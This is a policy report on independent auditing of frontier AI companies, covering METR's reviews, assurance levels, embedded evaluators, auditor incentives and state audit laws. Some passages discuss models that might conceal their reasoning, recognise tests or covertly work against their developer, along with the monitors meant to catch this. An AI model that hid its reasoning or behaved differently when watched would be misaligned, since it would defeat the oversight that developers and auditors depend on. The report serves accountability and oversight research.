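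The *report* should give the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommendations. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the two models was low, and rated the evidence and reasoning for each of Anthropic's main claims separately. It disagreed most with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that recognising a test, or acting on a bad goal, might be simple enough for a model to do without writing anything down, so Anthropic's alignment tests could rule out less than the company claimed. METR still thought this unlikely in a model with Opus 4's limited abilities.

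Every finding also needs conditions under which it expires. Brundage and colleagues would tie each one to a model version, a safety configuration and a route to users, and match the frequency of checks to how fast the thing being checked changes. An auditor might examine how a company makes decisions once or twice a year, review each major release when it comes out, and use software to monitor the filter settings continuously. Raising the filter's cut-off from 50 to 70 should trigger an alert the same day, because with only a yearly audit, people could keep relying on the old miss rate for months.

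### What later reviews found

OpenAI's gpt-oss needed a different kind of review because anyone can download its weights and remove its safeguards. OpenAI therefore trained a version of the model for misuse, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and METR reviewed the method. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a methodology review. The reviewer checks whether the tests measure the right thing, for example whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. This kind of review is most useful early, when the developer can still change the tests. The reviewer cannot catch mistakes made while running the tests, and learns little about the rest of the company.

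In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed with the company that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it found several supporting claims weak, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence to use, but it would not have been available when deciding whether to release the model.

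METR's review of another part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how little evidence can support an important claim. Anthropic had to judge whether its models could automate AI research. According to METR, the models already scored near the maximum on most of the company's autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. These employees are well informed and may be right, but they work for the company, and a survey that small can easily miss a problem that only a few teams would notice.

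The best example so far of what inside access can add came in November 2026. Anthropic has committed to having stricter security and internal monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it reported that it had not reached this threshold and invited METR to check, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR spent about 11 weeks checking, with access to test scores for unreleased models, data about training, and interviews with researchers.

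METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. METR's overall estimate was also about double the earlier pace, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

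The public wording was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it how close Anthropic thought it might be to its own threshold. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

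Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but the public cannot see most of the reasoning behind that number. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In the 2025 pilot, by contrast, METR had found the redactions small and reasonable. METR did at least have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

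### Four levels of assurance

The AI Assurance Levels measure confidence in an audit's conclusion, not the safety of the company, so an audit at a high level could still find that the company is unsafe. Brundage and colleagues give rough estimates of the costs.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
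| Access | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Some model internals; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | All weights and training data; any system, process or decision | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections |
| Methods | Private tests; limited red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Repeating some company tests; extensive red-teaming; matching the audited model to the deployed one | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers |
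| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Sloppiness; cherry-picked results; policies that staff do not follow | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |
| Can miss | Undisclosed systems; differences between documents and practice; any concealment | Problems in systems nobody sampled; long-running concealment | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Entirely new ways to cheat |
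| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The largest practical difference is between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them at face value, while at AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. AAL-2 auditors still assume that the systems they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

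As of December 2026, the forecasts for the higher levels look too optimistic. AAL-1 was possible, and Brundage and colleagues count METR's pilot review among the first examples. AAL-2 has been achieved only in part, and later than forecast. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic comes closest. It drew on internal data and staff interviews, but it concentrated on how fast the company was improving its models. A full AAL-2 audit would also have to cover the company's safeguards and check that the models it tested were the ones in use.

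AAL-3 seems very unlikely by early 2027. It would require an auditor with the authority to examine anything in the company, and METR did not have unrestricted access even for a single question. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which might eventually make continuous monitoring easier. AAL-4 also depends on hardware checks that are not ready for this use. The forecasts for both levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon, so slow progress may be partly due to a lack of money rather than a technical obstacle.

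### Reviews of whether a company follows its own rules

A company that is not ready for a full audit could start with an independent review of whether it is following its own published safety framework, as Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Such reviews could reassure outsiders and the company's staff, and make companies more likely to keep their promises. They could also leak sensitive information, cost money and damage a company's reputation. Homewood and colleagues therefore offer minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, which differ, for example, in what the reviewer can see and how much the public learns.

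A compliance review might have helped in the dispute between the Midas Project and OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on what OpenAI had meant when it wrote its framework. A reviewer could have read the drafts and emails from that time, interviewed the people who wrote the framework, and looked at the tests OpenAI relied on.

Unlike an audit, a compliance review does not judge the promise itself, so a company with a vague framework can pass easily. A review is still worth having when the promise is specific. Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one year is specific enough that METR's findings are directly relevant to it.

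### Looking for deployments without the filter

An audit of the company can help with all four parts of the filter claim, but inside access helps most in searching for unfiltered deployments. The auditor should start from the company's infrastructure records, which show every group of machines that has loaded a copy of the model, rather than from the product team's list of deployments. For each group, the auditor asks what sends it requests, whether those requests pass through the filter, which settings can turn the filter off, and who can change those settings. Interviews with the engineers who run internal tools and contractor platforms help find routes to the model that the records describe poorly.

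Sampling works poorly for this part of the claim. Suppose a company has 40 deployments and one lacks the filter. An auditor who checks ten at random has a 25% chance of finding it, and checking twenty raises the chance to 50%. AAL-2 audits rely on samples, so they could easily miss a case like Anthropic's contractor traffic. Software can read the filter setting on all 40 deployments, so the auditor can reserve the slow work for confirming that the setting works as labeled.

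Measuring chip use would be less helpful in this case. The contractors' 133 million exchanges over eleven months come to about 400,000 a day. At a company with a large public service, the computing used for these exchanges might be too small to stand out from ordinary accounting errors. Chip records are much better for finding a large secret training run than a small deployment with the wrong setting.

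Even a complete check of the infrastructure records would miss weights that someone had copied to machines the records don't cover. Brundage and colleagues note that a person can carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. At AAL-2, an auditor could therefore honestly conclude that they found no unfiltered deployment among those in the company's records on a given date, but not that none exists.

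### Cost, checklists and the shortage of auditors

The largest developers can easily afford a few million dollars a year for audits. KSL reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was preparing what could be the biggest stock market flotation ever. The fee matters more for a small developer whose models are nearly as good as the best. Engineers also have to answer questions, prepare records and set up secure access, and the more auditors see, the more they could leak. Companies that volunteer for audits take on burdens that their less careful competitors avoid, which is one argument for requiring audits by law.

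Another worry is that auditors will merely work through checklists, and that companies will improve whatever the auditors check whether or not the risk falls. Financial audits did not prevent the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues want audits to have fixed goals but to let auditors choose their own tests and widen the scope if they find something odd. Checklists are still useful when auditors question the answers. METR's list of assumptions led to the correction about Anthropic's training, but only because METR did not accept the first answer.

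The shortage of auditors is the most serious of these problems. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that few organisations could do this work rigorously and securely. Business Standard reported that METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers a year later, despite having raised money. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks and covered one main question. A full audit also needs specialists in security, biology and corporate decision-making, and few organisations employ all three.

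Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialist firms for parts of the work, that academics train as part-time auditors, and that software take over repetitive checks. These measures should help, but training people takes time, and somebody still has to judge what the software finds. For now it makes sense to reserve the deepest audits for the few companies with the most capable models. If governments or customers demanded AAL-2 from every developer now, many of the audits labeled AAL-2 would probably only reach AAL-1.

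## Can auditors be independent of the companies they audit?

An auditor's independence depends on who picks the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who controls access and who decides what gets published. A company that gives up some of these powers can still use the others to get the audit it wants. In 2025, for example, while the contractors' traffic went unfiltered, Anthropic could have got a true and favourable report from an honest auditor by limiting the audit to its public products.

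Until recently, developers kept nearly all of these powers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and had to keep confidential both the contract terms and whatever they learned from an unreleased model. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and the one example on record is mild. METR (2025) disclosed that OpenAI had asked it to cut a reference to an unpublished draft from its summary of the gpt-oss review, and that this did not change METR's conclusions. But the right to approve a report includes the right to block it, and a tester under such a contract might not be free to disclose that its report had been blocked.

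OpenAI also offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and promises that payment never depends on the results. That rules out the most direct kind of pressure, but an assessor may still wonder whether a harsh report will lose it the next contract.

METR avoids most of this problem by relying on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free model access, including credits that OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face investigation. It has also criticized companies that give it access. In November, for example, it found that Anthropic's risk report understated how fast the company's AI was improving. But METR still depends on the companies for access, and a developer that dislikes a report could choose not to invite it back.

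### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies and letting them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed editorial independence within days. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publications on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its talks. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

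Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees got desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six work separately from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their material.

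OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research is sending a team of six for four months. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will study models' internals during training.

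| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Close to that of internal risk teams, but no customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | No veto; redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | More limited than METR's | Needs Anthropic's approval |
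| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Selected models, data and records; pre-approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one training run | Saved versions of the model, samples of its work and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information; its evaluators can disclose major redactions |
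| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, tests and safety documents, for six weeks | No results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access", which neither side has defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR has clearly better terms at Anthropic than any assessor has at OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI responded that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors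 can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

OpenAI also has more say over the people involved. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. But it made a real concession by letting METR set its own priorities within that one training run.

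Goodfire is the hardest of the four to call an auditor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Helping a company fix its models may be very useful for safety, but it is a different job from telling the public whether the company's claims are true.

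Anthropic's arrangement has a similar weakness. The company wants evaluators to hold no stake in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally, but one of them, the AI business Faculty, is owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards together. Faculty could therefore end up assessing safeguards that its parent company helped to build.

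None of OpenAI's four assignments covers the filter claim. At Anthropic, the most natural choice to check it is SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter that disclosed the contractor traffic. But SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and can't publish without the company's permission. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after this review. If METR's team chose to spend time on biology, it could probably trace which deployments run without the filter, but it would have to work without customer data.

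### Redactions, delays and vetoes

A company can remove a great deal from an auditor's report even without a veto over it, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR conceded that the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

That assessment began before the embedding agreement and is separate from it, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish pointed out in the statement ETV Bharat printed. The new agreement limits redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the categories cover. Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, and an estimate of how fast its models are improving depends on those details. If the categories include them, METR could lose the same evidence again, though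 this time it could object in public.

Some redactions are justified, since an auditor who finds an unfiltered route to a model shouldn't publish directions to it. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, therefore went too far when he told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, makes the more useful point that companies will decide on redactions for political and commercial reasons, whatever the technical rules are. It therefore matters a great deal that the developer settles disagreements over redactions at both companies.

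An unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. Suppose an engineer mentions that a contractor platform runs without a filter. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't get the platform's settings, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule makes some sense because engineers are sometimes wrong about systems they don't run, but it works fairly only if the auditor has enough access to check what people say.

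Delaying an auditor's report gets less attention than vetoing it, but may do almost as much damage. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, lets the company ask assessors to postpone publication. A delay of a few weeks is reasonable if engineers need the time to fix a vulnerability, but after a few months the report could describe a model nobody uses any more. METR proposed in October that developers commit to timely publication, and setting a fixed maximum delay would be an easy way to make that commitment.

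### The dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor who interviews staff needs them to speak freely. In early October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He wrote that the company told him verbally it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had communicated or when. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked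 intellectual property, which he denied. In an open letter, the three warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking openly.

OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In its full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it added that the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

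Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has evidence of a serious leak that it can't properly publish, or whether it punished people for being too candid with an auditor. Balesni also feared that the company would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was one of the four assessors it signed up the following month.

The effect on auditing is bad under either account. OpenAI employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information, that at least one of them was assigned to talk to the auditor, and that nobody has publicly explained what was and wasn't allowed. Careful employees will say less as a result. The terms OpenAI then agreed with Apollo don't help much. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, OpenAI must be told before any substantive conversation, so an engineer worried about a missing filter couldn't discuss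 it with them without the company knowing he wanted to talk.

METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Staff would also need a written rule on what they may tell an auditor, and a promise that the company won't punish them for saying anything the rule allows.

### What happened when auditors' incentives changed

The best experimental evidence on auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

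They worked with the regulator for two years and put a randomly chosen half of 473 plants under new rules. Those plants no longer chose their own auditors. Instead, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the audits, engineers repeated about a fifth of the auditors' readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

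Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules were more honest under the new ones, so the old results weren't just due to a few crooked firms.

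The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the random assignment would have achieved without the central fund or the repeat measurements. This matters for AI because the repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy. Anyone with the right instrument can remeasure the soot in a chimney. Some parts of the filter claim can also be remeasured, since a second team could estimate the miss rate with new requests drawn in the same way, or recount the requests that passed through the filter. But if an auditor concludes that a model has no hidden aims, or that the risk of sabotage is "very low", nobody has an instrument that can check that conclusion.

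An overseer could partly address this by planting faults. For example, it could arrange with the developer to run a harmless test deployment without a filter, then see whether the auditor found that the filter was missing. *AuditBench* already uses models in a similar way to test investigators' tools.

Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, while an AI auditor might do only one or two large audits a year. If an overseer rechecked one audit in five, an auditor doing one a year could go several years without a recheck. It would make more sense to recheck a fifth of the findings in every audit.

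There is probably less misreporting to correct in AI auditing at present, too. Many Gujarat auditors seem to have sold passing grades. METR's staff work for a donor-funded nonprofit because they worry about AI, and nothing suggests that they distort their results for money. The Gujarat experiment is a better guide to what will happen if AI auditing becomes an ordinary business, with dozens of firms competing for developers' fees.

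### Should governments license private verifiers?

Several proposals would have AI companies pay private firms to oversee them. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to meet the government's targets more effectively and cheaply, and could lose their licences if they failed to meet them. This approach is attractive because governments struggle to hire enough technical staff or to rewrite rules as fast as AI changes.

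Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues for a voluntary version. Developers certified by a licensed "independent verification organisation" would get partial protection from some lawsuits. He thinks this would separate technical facts from political choices about what to do with them.

Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, argues against the idea in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. He mainly compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank took it to a competitor that was more willing to give it. The agencies had government approval, much as the verifiers would. But an agency that refused to give the rating a bank wanted lost business immediately, while any penalty for an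 inaccurate rating was years away and too small to threaten the firm.

AI auditors could face the same incentive. According to Scholl, FTX's accountants paid a $745,000 fine after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. A moderately thorough audit of a frontier developer costs $1 million or more, so an auditor that displeased one client could lose more in a single year's fees than those accountants paid for missing one of the largest frauds in recent history. Because there are so few frontier developers, each client would matter even more to an auditor than a single bank did to a rating agency.

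Scholl also notes that people who buy a building want strict fire inspections because a fire would endanger them, but some buyers of AI might be happy with a lenient verifier, since much of the harm from a misused model would fall on other people. The liability protection in Freedman's plan could add to this problem, because a certificate from a lenient verifier would reduce victims' chance of compensation.

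Independent verification can be worth having even if politicians argue about the results. Vaccines are safe and still politically disputed, but regulators and doctors make better decisions about them because someone ran the trials. Scholl is right that verification won't insulate the facts about AI from politics either, but this is a weaker argument than his other one.

Scholl's criticism applies less to Hadfield and Clark's plan than to Freedman's. Companies couldn't opt out, and the private regulator could itself impose meaningful penalties, a power that Scholl says is missing from Fathom's proposal. But both plans still let developers choose who checks them, which risks repeating what happened in Gujarat. Auditors there formally answered to a state regulator, but they reported false readings until the hiring arrangement changed and their work was checked.

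### Which remedies would help?

*Pooled funding* breaks the link between a particular report and a particular fee. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and someone else would pay the auditor from it. This would help commercial auditors most. METR already has no fee to lose, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It is limited mainly by what companies let it see, which a fund wouldn't change.

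*Random assignment* stops companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to make private verifiers innovate. But auditors could compete on accuracy instead, as they did in the second year in Gujarat. An overseer could recheck their findings, give more work to the accurate auditors and drop the others. A more serious problem is that few organisations can do these audits at all, and choosing at random from three names doesn't achieve much. An embedded team also takes months to learn a company's systems, so frequent reassignment would waste a lot of effort. For now, it may be enough for somebody other than the developer to choose the auditor.

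*Cooling-off periods* bar auditors from taking a job with a company soon after examining it. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they recently oversaw. The same rule would suit embedded AI evaluators, who might otherwise see the company they are evaluating as their next employer.

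A waiting period doesn't stop auditors from becoming friends with the people they audit. Chiodo worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people they like, and Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating people through the team every year or so would help, though the team would lose some expertise. Having colleagues outside the company review the draft would also help, but METR's embedded team can't easily do this because the information barrier that protects Anthropic's secrets also separates the team from the rest of METR.

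A more important difference between bank examiners and METR is that examiners work for the government, so a bank can't choose or dismiss them. Examiners are less free than METR to publish what they find, since their reports are usually confidential, but the reports are read by a regulator with the power to act on them.

*An overseer of auditors* would make the other remedies practical by running the fund, assigning the auditors and rechecking their work. After the Enron scandal, the US Congress created one for accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit listed companies. In AI, an overseer could also settle disputes over redactions. An opinion article in Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold from the public. The published version would still record the evaluator's conclusion,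 the reasons for any cuts and any serious disagreement.

Such a reviewer is the remedy most worth trying first, because it needs only a few people with the right clearances and Anthropic and OpenAI could agree to it by contract now. In November, it would have let someone other than Anthropic judge how much of METR's evidence had to be removed. But developers could leave a voluntary scheme after a decision they disliked, and only a law could stop them.

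## What can regulators demand, inspect and punish?

Few laws yet force developers to accept outside checks. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework, but the law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to check that a company follows it. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The European Union already has a regulator that can question developers and test their models itself.

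### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to hire a third party once a year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act. Illinois is the only state with such a rule, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed puts most of a developer's duties in Section 10, including the duty to comply with its own framework. If a developer promises in its framework to run a biology filter on every deployment, the auditor has to find out whether it does, and the developer has to provide all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. But almost any arrangement would pass if the developer promised only "appropriate safeguards".

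Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. On a plain reading, the auditor should therefore check the company's public safety claims as well as its framework. Checking those claims could become the most useful part of the audit, though the act doesn't specify how many the auditor has to examine. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit doesn't have to cover them.

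The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have enough authority. The auditor also lists everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report. The report must also describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. This requirement helps outsiders most, because they can then tell an audit that examined server logs from one that only read policies. The act sets no minimum depth, so a fairly shallow audit, close to AAL-1, might satisfy it.

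The independence rules are weak. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year. A similar arrangement led auditors in Gujarat to report false pollution readings. Illinois has no plan to recheck auditors' work.

State officials also see less than the auditor does, because they get only the redacted report, even if they ask for access. When deciding whether to sue a company, the attorney general may therefore have to rely on a document that the company has edited. But the act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

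Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, publishing a false statement and breaking the company's own framework. A bad audit result isn't itself a violation, but it would be good evidence of one. The maximum penalty for a first violation is about the cost of the cheapest AAL-2 audit, so a company that cared only about money would gain little by getting audited in the first year.

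### Can anyone do these audits?

NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, asked Pritzker to veto the bill. *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act VETO REQUEST* (Bos, 2026) objects that auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which nobody has developed for frontier model safety. It argues that companies would face penalties for failing to do something impossible, because there is no agreed method and no body that certifies auditors.

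NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls this argument weak. Auditors and developers have until 2028 to prepare, and the requirement may encourage people to develop standards. The audit is also modest, because it checks whether a company keeps its own promises rather than whether its safeguards are adequate. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill.

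Bos is wrong that the task is impossible. Even without an agreed standard for a safe model, an auditor can check whether a filter runs where the company promised. But she has a point about consistency, since two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both call the company compliant. The Center's second reply also has a drawback, because the public learns less about safety from a clean report when the audit is more modest. The Center itself warns that nobody can meaningfully audit a promise that a company "may" ask outside experts for advice. It suggests that the Illinois emergency agency publish guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, which would help a great deal if it set minimum access and sample sizes.

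California has started with the auditors instead. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example over a conflict of interest. The company being assessed can pay the organisation, provided the fee is at market rates and does not depend on the result.

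The agency also has to consider whether an organisation depends operationally on the company it assesses, which may be hard to judge. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, for a model in the same family as one that took part in the attack. The credits made a large investigation possible, but OpenAI could presumably have stopped supplying them.

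No developer has to use one of these organisations. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers therefore can't buy immunity from a lenient auditor, as they might have under Fathom's plan for private verifiers. But they also have less reason to pay for an audit.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry and bars unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia's HB 797 only orders a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors, so a licensing bill could follow in early 2027.

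Illinois requires audits but does not vet the auditors. California will vet and designate auditors, but audits there will be voluntary. A developer could hire a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit, which would partly answer NetChoice's objection. However, California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois requirement starts, so the first audits may begin before California has designated anyone.

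### When is a false safety claim illegal?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has banned frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). SB 315 has nearly identical wording.

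The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. A developer might announce that every deployment has a biology filter when a contractor platform has run without one for months. If its staff believed the announcement, they acted in good faith, but whether they acted reasonably depends on what they did to check. A developer that had read the filter setting on every deployment the week before would have a much better defence than one that had asked a product manager. This gives developers a reason to verify their claims before publishing them.

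It also gives them a reason to be vague. An attorney general could disprove "every deployment has a filter" with one counterexample, but would struggle to disprove "we have strong safeguards". Both states prohibit all frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but their penalty clauses cover only the large ones. Only the attorney general can bring a case, so a watchdog such as the Midas Project can complain about a company but can't sue it under these laws.

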